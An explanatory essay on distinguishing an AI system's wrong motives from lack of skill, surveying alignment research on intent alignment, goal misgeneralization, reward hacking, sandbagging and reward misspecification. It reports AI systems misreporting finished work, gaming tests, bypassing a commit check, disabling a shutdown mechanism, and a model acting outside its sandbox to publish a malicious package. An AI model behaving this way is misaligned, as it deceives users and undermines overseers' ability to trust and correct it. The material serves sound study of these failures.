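# Mistaking an AI system's wrong motives for lack of skill, and the reverse: which error costs more

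## What separates a motive problem from a skill problem?

An AI system has a skill problem when it fails at a task because it lacks the necessary knowledge or ability, and a motive problem when it has the ability but is disposed towards something other than what its user wanted. "Motive" here means the outcome a system reliably steers towards and implies no inner experience. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, have drawn this distinction in several ways since the late 2010s. It matters in practice because lack of skill calls for a larger model, more training on the task or better tools, while a wrong aim calls for training that changes the aim. A developer who mistakes the cause will spend effort on the wrong repair and may make the system worse.

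### One failure, two explanations

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a broken program. The assistant changes some code, runs the tests and reports that the job is finished, but the program still does not work. The assistant may have been unable to tell, or its training may have rewarded it for making tests pass, and it did only that.

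*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, a user complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after the user objected, and found that the routine threw away every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The paper sampled 435 work reports and checked them against the agents' own records, and 162 contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or failed to support.

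When an agent reports a fix that didn't fix the problem, the false report alone can't show whether the cause was a wrong motive or a lack of skill. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves that question open. It defines an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. This definition is good for counting false reports because it requires no guess about intent, but it doesn't show what a developer needs to repair.

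There is evidence for the skill explanation. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), researchers gave a coding agent tasks in business software and found that it almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. They trace this to the feedback the agent received. A misspelt field name raises an error at once, but the agent gets no warning when it breaches company policy. They also suspect that training on code, which rewards passing tests and error-free runs, teaches an agent to assume that code that runs has done the task correctly. This second cause is close to a motive explanation because it involves what the agent was rewarded for.

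In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that, in his experience, AI systems on hard tasks oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and blames training that rewards whatever looks good to the grader on tasks that are hard to check. He suspects the pattern is a jumble of habits that happened to score well in training, and does not think it comes from a coherent bad goal or deliberate sabotage. He also concedes that for many of his examples it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability.

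The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models that cheated on its tests showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

The same episode can contain both problems. An assistant that cannot find a bug in a program has a skill problem with the program. If it has seen the program fail and reports success anyway, it also has a motive problem with the report, because it could have reported accurately. So it helps to ask separately, for each thing the user wanted, whether the assistant could have done it.

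### Proxies and reward hacking

The motive explanation depends on how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a score, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (automatic checks on small parts of a program) stands in for working code.

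*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual coding version. Developers take a public software project, find a reported problem that was later fixed, and reset the code to its state before the fix. The system in training gets the code and the description of the problem, but not the tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Its reward depends on how its work does on those hidden tests, so a pass only approximates a correct fix.

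Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy without doing what the proxy is meant to measure. A coding assistant can delete or alter the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or make the program exit early with a success code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model can reward-hack out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. Such a habit still counts as a motive problem if the model could have done the real work.

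In its 2025 guidance on cheating in AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST sets aside whether a model understood, or should have understood, that its solution broke the rules. That is right for NIST's purpose, because a loophole spoils a measurement regardless of why the model used it. But a developer deciding how to fix the model can't set the question aside so easily.

### Trying to do what someone wants

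The best-known version of the distinction comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano later settled on the term "intent alignment." A system that tries and fails still meets this definition.

Christiano's model of an aligned AI is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. This assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or know too little about H to see that H would mind, and still be aligned. Christiano allows that the assistant might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

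Christiano makes the definition precise with a distinction from philosophy. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Read *de re*, about the thing itself, A is not trying to do what H wants, because A is trying to buy apples and H does not want apples. Read *de dicto*, about the description, A is trying to do "what H wants", whatever that turns out to be, and has a false belief about it. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading. He grants that the *de re* reading would be defensible, but it would bring in many problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

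Knowledge and alignment are therefore separate properties. If the assistant learned everything about H, it would stop buying apples and become a better assistant. In Christiano's terms it would be no more aligned, because it was already trying to do what H wanted. Conversely, the coding assistant that aims only at passing tests is not aligned even when the tests are thorough and the program works, because it still isn't trying to do what the programmer wanted.

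Christiano acknowledges that "aligned" may have no meaning for a system of very low ability, since a system that cannot even recognise H can hardly be for or against H's wishes. He also says it is unclear how to apply "motive" to an AI system, and warns against inferring the motive directly from the training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximise it. Likewise, the fact that training rewarded the coding assistant for passing tests does not prove that it aims to pass them.

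A harder objection is that a system could misunderstand its user's wishes so badly that it pursues something unrelated to them, and someone could still say it was "trying". It is then unclear where a bad guess about what H wants ends and a different goal begins. The apples case offers a partial answer. If A learns that H prefers oranges, A buys oranges. A system with a different aim would have no reason to change course when it learned this, or would change only where someone might notice. The difference is real, though investigators find the two hard to tell apart in practice.

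In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls a system intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the goal its behaviour points to would do people no harm. He calls it capability robust if it pursues that goal well even in circumstances unlike its training. A system with both properties takes actions that people would not judge to be bad. Having only one of them doesn't guarantee this, so skill still matters when the motive is good.

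### Benign and malign failures

Also in 2018, Christiano divided failures into benign and malign by their effects on the world. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly in a situation it doesn't know how to handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it like a software vulnerability. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently, but uses its intelligence to pursue a goal nobody intended.

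Christiano compares benign failures to human incompetence, which can be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough. But benign failures push in no particular direction, whereas malign failures systematically favour whatever the system pursues at the expense of what people value. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case, but had some hope of ruling out malign ones.

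Christiano also admitted that the line is not always crisp. For example, a system might predict a person's preferences and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, that is an ordinary lack of knowledge, but the search then optimizes as hard as it can for something at odds with what the person wants, so incompetence in one part causes a malign failure of the whole system. He hoped the line would be sharper for systems designed to accept correction instead of acting on their own best estimate of what is optimal, but he called that hope highly speculative.

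Google DeepMind has since built a similar division into its safety planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow. In their example of a mistake, an AI system running a power grid burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Their definition of "knowingly" is broad enough to include even an "instinctive" bias left by training, so their category of misalignment is close to a motive problem.

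They define their categories by remedy. For mistakes, they list better capabilities, keeping systems out of situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on the safety of each action, and gradual release. For misalignment, they propose better human oversight during training, backed by monitoring and limits on access in case the training fails. They warn that real cases will mix the categories.

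### Why more robustness is not always good

Engineers call a system robust when it keeps working in conditions that differ from those of its training. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) divides robustness, which engineers usually treat as a single quantity, into two axes. One measures how well a system's capabilities hold up when conditions change, and the other measures how well its alignment with the intended objective holds up.

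A system can break because its capabilities fail, or it can competently achieve the wrong thing because its objective drifts while its capabilities hold up. Mikulik matches these outcomes to Christiano's benign and malign failures, respectively. He thinks the second is more dangerous in general, since a capable enough system might, for instance, hinder attempts to shut it down. He concludes that making capabilities more robust is good only as far as alignment is equally robust, and that for some systems, people should prefer total confusion in a new situation to skilful pursuit of the wrong objective.

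Mikulik points out that there was no obvious way to measure the capability and alignment axes separately, although researchers can measure robustness as a single quantity by comparing performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. One reader of his note added that capability failures might fade as systems grow while alignment failures get worse, which would make confusing the two more serious.

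In CoinRun, a simple video game, a player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin during training, and seems to have been easier to learn than getting the coin.

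In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a capability failure. They changed the contrast of the image that the agent receives, which corrupted its view of the level. In Mikulik's picture, this is the opposite kind of failure, where the skill itself does not carry over to the new conditions.

Their formal definition tries to capture the difference. Take the path that an agent follows in the new conditions, and ask how probable that path is under each of two hypotheses: that the agent is pursuing some goal, or that it is a mere device carrying out a fixed routine. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average over its paths,

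P(path | goal-directed) > P(path | not goal-directed).

One can use Bayes' rule to infer from the same path which goals are likely. Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities only in a small grid world, because an exact calculation is infeasible for most real systems.

Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels changed what this agent learned, and it pursued the coin far more reliably. More running and jumping practice on the old levels would not have helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

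Even so, the CoinRun example is not as clear a case of a motive problem as it looks. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined a CoinRun agent and found signs that its internal state does not represent the coin at all. One could call that a skill problem, since an agent that cannot register the coin may be unable to fetch it. But the agent probably never learned to register the coin because its training gave it no reason to, and the repair that worked fits that explanation.

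### Abstention, and the four cells

Training meant to change a language model's disposition is often honesty training, which rewards the model for not asserting falsehoods, or refusal training, which rewards it for declining certain requests. Both teach abstention, or declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, counts "I don't know", "I am not sure" and replies that point out a fault in the question as abstention. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates abstention over an ambiguous question, over a gap in the model's knowledge, and over safety. A model may use the same words whether it abstains for safety, which reflects a disposition, or for lack of knowledge, which reflects a limit of skill.

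Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and abstains on the other 20. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. If it would have got 8 of the other 20 right, those 8 are cases of over-abstention. Hedging is the milder habit of expressing more doubt in an answer than the model's accuracy warrants. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

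Setting the true cause of a failure against the remedy a developer chooses gives four cells.

| True cause | Remedy: more capability | Remedy: training to change a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Skill problem | Right remedy: the coding assistant learns to notice that the program fails, and to fix it | Skill read as motive |
| Motive problem | Motive read as skill | Right remedy: the coding assistant stops settling for passing tests |

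Treating a motive problem as a skill problem will probably produce a system that pursues the same wrong aim more effectively and whose failures are harder to see. If a skill problem is treated as a motive problem, the system will probably know no more than before but abstain or hedge more often, including on questions it could have answered.

If the coding assistant aims to pass tests rather than fix the program, but its developer decides that it just isn't good enough yet, the natural next step is to train a larger model against the same tests. Scores will rise, but the training won't distinguish between fixing programs and finding tricks that pass the tests. Fixing the program may become the easiest way for a strong enough assistant to pass, but that depends on the tests, not on training a larger model.

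Now suppose the assistant could not see the bug, but the developer concludes that it lied and penalises every false claim of success. The assistant still cannot tell finished jobs from unfinished ones, so it can learn to claim success less often, whether or not the job is finished. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models do learn something like this, imitating the surface pattern of abstention without expressing real uncertainty. The penalty may still do some good, because a programmer who reads "I have not confirmed that this works" will at least run the program before relying on it.

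## How does the wrong diagnosis come about?

A developer usually starts from a record of what the system did, and that record often fits either wrong motives or a lack of skill. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT, calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure then comes from a lack of capability, a lack of alignment, or both. To show that a system is misaligned, a developer has to prove that it could have done the task, which Leike says is very hard when the system doesn't do it.

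His example is a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or their employer may have forbidden them to give it. The two cases sound the same over the phone, and the customer would have to snoop around the call centre to tell which it was. Other cases are easy to diagnose. When a computer restarts without saving a file, nobody doubts that it was able to save the file.

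Leike's test puts the burden of proof on the person who suspects a motive problem. If no one can show that the system has the ability, developers may be tempted to blame the failure on a lack of skill, though perhaps no one found the right way to ask. Even a careful developer can therefore mistake a motive problem for a lack of skill.

The opposite error tends to start with an alarming action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who investigate such actions, collects ten cases that looked sinister but turned out to have benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the instruction to allow the shutdown conflicted with the instruction to finish the problems, and the behaviour disappeared once the investigators made clear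 which took priority.

### Why more observation does not settle it

A record of an AI system's actions, however long, cannot by itself show whether wrong motives or lack of skill caused its failures. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how a machine could infer human preferences from human actions, but the mathematics applies equally to an AI system.

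They describe an agent's behaviour as a policy π, a rule that gives its action in every situation. A reward function R represents what the agent wants, by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

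p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The proof is simple, since a planner can ignore R and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal, even for an observer who can predict everything the agent will do.

Two implausible explanations both fit the record of the coding assistant that reports success on a broken program. In the first, the assistant plans perfectly and its goal gives 1 point for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, so it wanted to make exactly that false report. In the second, its goal penalises whatever it does and its planner always picks the worst available action, so it wanted to do anything but make that report and is as incompetent as it could be.

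The usual way out is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and the silly explanations come out among the simplest. They need little more than a copy of the policy, and every explanation has to contain that much. A sensible explanation also has a mirror image. If −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then

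−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the exact opposite goal fits the same behaviour and is about as simple. This part of the argument is less strict than the first theorem, because program length depends on the programming language and no one has settled which languages count as reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing piece is a "normative assumption" about the goal or the planner, which observation cannot supply. In a discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one commenter replied that people have extra information all the time. The commenter argued that people can often tell incompetence from bad intent in each other, and that they can experiment on AI systems with prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Armstrong and Mindermann would accept part of this, since they observe that people often agree about who is being irrational and so must share some assumptions.

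The reply is right about practice, but the two experiments it mentions add different things. A new prompt only produces more behaviour, and the theorem holds even if the observer already knows all of the model's behaviour. Prompting helps only with a further assumption, for instance that a model that can solve a problem under one wording can also solve it under another. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can show how small a change is enough to produce the missing behaviour. No list of the model's actions contains that information, though it still needs interpreting. A diagnosis can go wrong because an assumption of this kind was false, and investigators seldom write these assumptions down.

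### Showing the ability in another setting

The most direct way to meet Leike's test is to get the system to do the task in another setting. Researchers practise this on models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard ways to set up such a model. Experimenters can give it an incentive to do badly and instruct it to do so, or they can train it to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a certain string, which acts as a password.

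The lighter methods of recovering the ability change only the input. Experimenters put five solved examples before the question, or write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations is a heavier method that works well and needs only a few demonstrations. A model that starts succeeding after so few probably didn't learn the subject from them. After many thousands, a developer couldn't tell whether the training had revealed a skill or taught it.

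*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out that prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability. Its method edits the model's internal activity at a few chosen places while the model runs, and on password-locked models it recovers hidden ability as well as fine-tuning does.

If any of these methods works, the model probably had the ability already, but if they all fail, the ability may be missing or the methods may be too weak. A developer who tries a few prompts, gets nothing and orders more training on the task has treated a lower bound on the model's ability as a measurement of it. The experiments also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers hid the ability themselves and knew it was there to find.

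### Changing the situation

Investigators can also vary the conditions under which a system fails and check whether the failures depend on its incentives. A system that lacks a skill should fail more often as the task gets harder, but not when nobody is checking. If the failure rate changes with oversight, or with what the system stands to gain, a motive is the better explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends looking for such patterns in apparent-success-seeking, the habit of overselling work that Ryan Greenblatt described. The essay acknowledges that a single episode may never reveal whether the cause is motive or lack of skill, and that the question may not have an answer for a single episode.

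One of the essay's ten cases involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The investigators asked it to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, and gave it a set of problems for checking its progress. It often wrote the answers to those problems into the prompt. When the investigators made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped, and they concluded that poor judgement had been the cause. That is plausible, but the model may also have taken the instruction to keep notes as a sign that somebody cared whether it did this. A model trying to get a high score might have stopped for that reason.

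Such side effects are a common problem in these experiments. Another is that causes can mask each other. In an earlier investigation by the same group, Aditya and Gerson asked a later model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email pitching a company to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product to watch and target a population in Myanmar. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs, and in 35% after the researchers removed the ethically troubling material from the files. The rate came close to zero only when they removed several factors together, and some factors had no visible effect until stronger ones were gone. Someone testing one factor at a time would have wrongly concluded that a few of them had no effect.

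The investigators choose what to change by reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an action. They use it as a source of guesses, because the reasons a model writes down do not always drive its behaviour. In the email case, Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once, and the ethical material had the largest effect, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

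### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

*Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, turns these methods into a procedure. The researchers built six environments in which models act as agents and do something concerning. For each, they read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about the cause, then tested the hypotheses by changing the environment, using other methods where needed. Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they looked for independent experiments that pointed to the same conclusion.

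In one environment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and then commit a small file (record it in the project's history). The check blocks any commit while the library contains type errors, which are places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already had many of these errors, so the model could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

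The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly. If it mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended this when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. They concluded that the model has a real disposition to choose actions that take less effort.

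The first result alone would not rule out a lack of skill, because more errors also make the job harder. But the same model fixed all the errors in other runs, which meets Leike's test about as well as an experiment can.

Next they tested whether the model registered that the user would object when it took the shortcut. They reasoned that such a model would try to hide the shortcut, so they let the model choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would expose it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work.

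The researchers could not settle this case. The model may not have known that the user would object. It may also have recognised the choice as a test, found the question confusing, or known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover it up. The researchers count the result as weak evidence of innocence and add that they could easily be wrong.

The paper also found that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. If that is correct, a developer can't assume that a diagnosis of an older model applies to its successor, even when both cheat in the same way.

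A model may also have no single motive, since one part of its network may drive an action while another part represents the action as wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* avoids this problem by defining a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts. This definition is enough for choosing a repair, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when investigators can't find a simple factor.

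### A verdict that changed

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a diagnosis of several incidents and later took it back. The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5 during a hacking exercise. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

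Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its reasoning, Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation, so the company inferred that the models had attacked real targets believing they were fake. If so, the cause was a gap in knowledge. In its later assessment, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

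The new evidence came from the kinds of test described above. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the pieces as real. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the output as real at only three points, about 1% of its actions. The model was able to recognise a real system, but something in the situation kept it from using that ability.

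Anthropic then edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%. If a false belief had been driving the attack, correcting the belief should have reduced it. Only telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the uploads by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs.

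Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so it is not accusing the model of lying. This is still a motive problem as this report uses the term, because the model could have judged the evidence correctly but was inclined to continue with its task.

The first reading was an easy mistake to make. Anthropic tried out automated monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and they would have missed this incident because they too classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

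### What to assume when in doubt

Few failures get this much attention, so most diagnoses rely on a default assumption. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) had to choose one explicitly in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts in which people shared conversations with AI systems. They were looking for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as openly disobeying instructions.

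They collected 3,391,950 posts made between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model screened them first and kept 183,420, including any that were borderline, as instructed. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, but it was told to "default to mundane error" when it could not tell scheming from an ordinary error, and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. A score of 5 required clear evidence, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one. This left 895 posts, which described 698 separate incidents.

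The second default makes it more likely that wrong motives will be mistaken for lack of skill. A system that pursued its own goal is not counted as having wrong motives if an honest mistake would also explain the record it left.

The researchers had good reasons for the choice. The search terms included expressions of shock and fear, so the posts came disproportionately from alarmed people. Users exaggerate, leave out context and misread what they see. Early versions of the scoring gave marks that were too high, and many alarming cases had innocent explanations.

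Still, the default has a large effect on the result. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. A slightly stricter rule would have removed these 516, about three quarters of the total, and a more lenient one would have added an unknown number. The paper's main trend, a rise from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, is less affected if the share of ambiguous cases stayed about the same.

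To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. They agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans used the same scoring rules as the model, so these figures show that the rules can be applied consistently, but not that the verdicts are right.

This default is also likely to become less reliable over time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a competent misaligned model would tend to act where it has plausible deniability, and those are the cases that get recorded as mundane errors. How worrying this is depends on how much harm each mistake does.

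### Hallucination

Hallucination, where a language model invents something such as a book title or a date, is the hardest common failure to classify. The model lacks the fact, which is a skill problem, but it also made something up when it could have answered "I don't know", which may be a problem with its motives.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains separately how a model's errors arise and why they persist. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, produces errors for statistical reasons, so no motive is needed to explain them. If nothing lets the model distinguish a false statement from a true one, it will produce some false ones, just as a classifier mislabels cases that it can't tell apart. The errors then persist because most benchmarks reward guessing, and developers optimise their models to do well on benchmarks.

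A little arithmetic shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance beats admitting ignorance. Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. The average becomes

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues accordingly want to change how the established benchmarks score uncertain answers. They expect little from adding more hallucination tests alongside benchmarks that go on rewarding guesses.

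In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, the writer Ozy Brennan goes further and classes hallucination as a misalignment problem, along with sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) and coding agents rewriting tests to pass them. The argument follows Leike's test. Models can say "I don't know" and, according to Brennan, can work out when they are uncertain. Brennan adds that patterns of internal activity associated with lying appear when models hallucinate. Training rewarded guesses but not admissions of ignorance, so the models learned to guess.

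A reader objected that calling hallucination misalignment stretches the word, since every bug in ordinary software could then be called misalignment too. The reader argued that alignment became worth studying because machines might fail in a new way, by behaving as though they were actively hostile, and that most of Brennan's examples are nothing like that.

The objection is somewhat persuasive against the word "misalignment", which many people hear as a claim about danger. It is less persuasive against the diagnosis, because a system can have a motive problem without being hostile. Ordinary buggy software usually doesn't have a motive problem, because it wasn't able to do the right thing.

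Brennan's argument is weaker on another point, because a model that can produce the words "I don't know" may still be unable to tell when they are true. Knowing a fact, noticing that one doesn't know it, and saying so are separate abilities, and Leike's test applies to each. If the model can't notice its own ignorance, its confident guess reflects a lack of two skills, knowing the fact and noticing that it doesn't know it.

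To separate these cases for a given model, an experimenter could ask it the same questions under two scoring rules, one that penalises wrong answers and one that doesn't, and state the rule in the prompt. If the penalty makes the model withdraw mostly wrong answers, it could tell which answers were guesses and was guessing anyway when there was no penalty. If it withdraws the same proportion of right and wrong answers, it probably can't tell them apart, and training it to admit ignorance more often would remove correct answers along with wrong ones.

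Many hallucinations will turn out to involve both lack of skill and wrong motives, and they need both remedies. Suppose a model invents the date of an obscure treaty. With a search tool or better training data, it would get that date right but would still invent dates for events its sources don't cover. Under a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, it might learn to stop inventing dates, but the user would still need to look up the treaty's date.

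## What happens when a system with the wrong aim is made more capable?

The argument that it does harm to answer a motive problem with more capability has three premises:

1. A system's abilities serve whatever aim it has.
2. That aim differs from what its user wanted.
3. The difference does not show in the score that the developer watches.

If all three are true, making the system more capable will widen the gap between what it does and what people wanted, or make that gap harder to see, but any of the three can be false.

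A new ability helps a system pursue its aim only if it is relevant to that aim. A coding assistant that settles for passing tests gets no better at passing them by learning history. New abilities can also change what the assistant does, for instance if it comes to understand that the programmer cares about the program and not the tests. But understanding is not always enough. It is enough for Christiano's apple-buying assistant because that assistant is already trying to please.

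An assistant's aim can also differ from the user's and still lead to the same result. If the tests are thorough enough, an assistant that aims only to pass them has to fix the program. A stronger assistant may need more thorough tests, because it may quickly find a trick that a weaker one might never find. Trying out a proxy on a weaker system therefore doesn't prove that it is safe for a stronger one.

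Finally, the damage may be obvious. If the assistant deletes the tests, anyone who reads its changes will notice, and the developer can avoid training a larger model the same way.

Results can improve even as the gap between test scores and real quality widens. Suppose a stronger assistant scores 30 points higher on the tests and its programs are 10 points better. Its users are better off, although the developer now overestimates it. In experiments, real quality has also stayed flat or fallen while the score rose.

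### Larger agents with better scores and worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the argument on small reinforcement learning agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they defined a true reward, which stood for what people want, and at least one proxy that resembled it, making nine proxies in all. They trained the agents on a proxy and then scored them on the true reward.

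They raised the agents' capability in four ways:

- **Model size.** They enlarged the networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies.
- **Training steps.** In Riverraid, the true reward was for staying alive while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Longer training on the proxy raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.
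- **Action resolution.** They let the agents in the traffic simulation control acceleration more finely. Proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell.
- **Observation fidelity.** They increased random testing in the COVID simulation, so the agent knew more about who was infected. Proxy reward again stayed about the same, and true reward fell slightly.

In the last two experiments, a developer watching only the proxy would have seen no change at all.

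The traffic simulation shows how a reasonable proxy can fail. Cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, so the highway traffic flowed freely while the people in those cars stayed stuck.

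An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and cover the next kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, even with the stopped car counted as zero. But if that car takes ten minutes to get through, the average journey rises from 50 seconds to 96. The average journey time keeps rising the longer the car waits, with no upper limit, but the average speed stays at 22.5 because the car already counts as zero.

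In four of the five cases where larger models did worse, true reward dropped suddenly at some model size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, after abrupt changes in physics such as freezing. Stopping on the ramp is a different kind of behavior from careful merging, so the smaller agents' results would have given little warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related turning point, at which greater intelligence stops making a system safer.

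In the insulin simulation, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Using real prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, Pan and colleagues found that the larger agent's treatment cost more overall. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger agent must have given more than that many extra units for each visit it prevented.

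This result is weaker evidence than the traffic result, because it depends on whose wishes count as the true reward. The researchers had in mind a patient who is short of money, but a patient with good insurance would probably prefer the larger agent. The COVID result has the same weakness. The larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the general level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward included the political harm of acting before the public could see a reason to.

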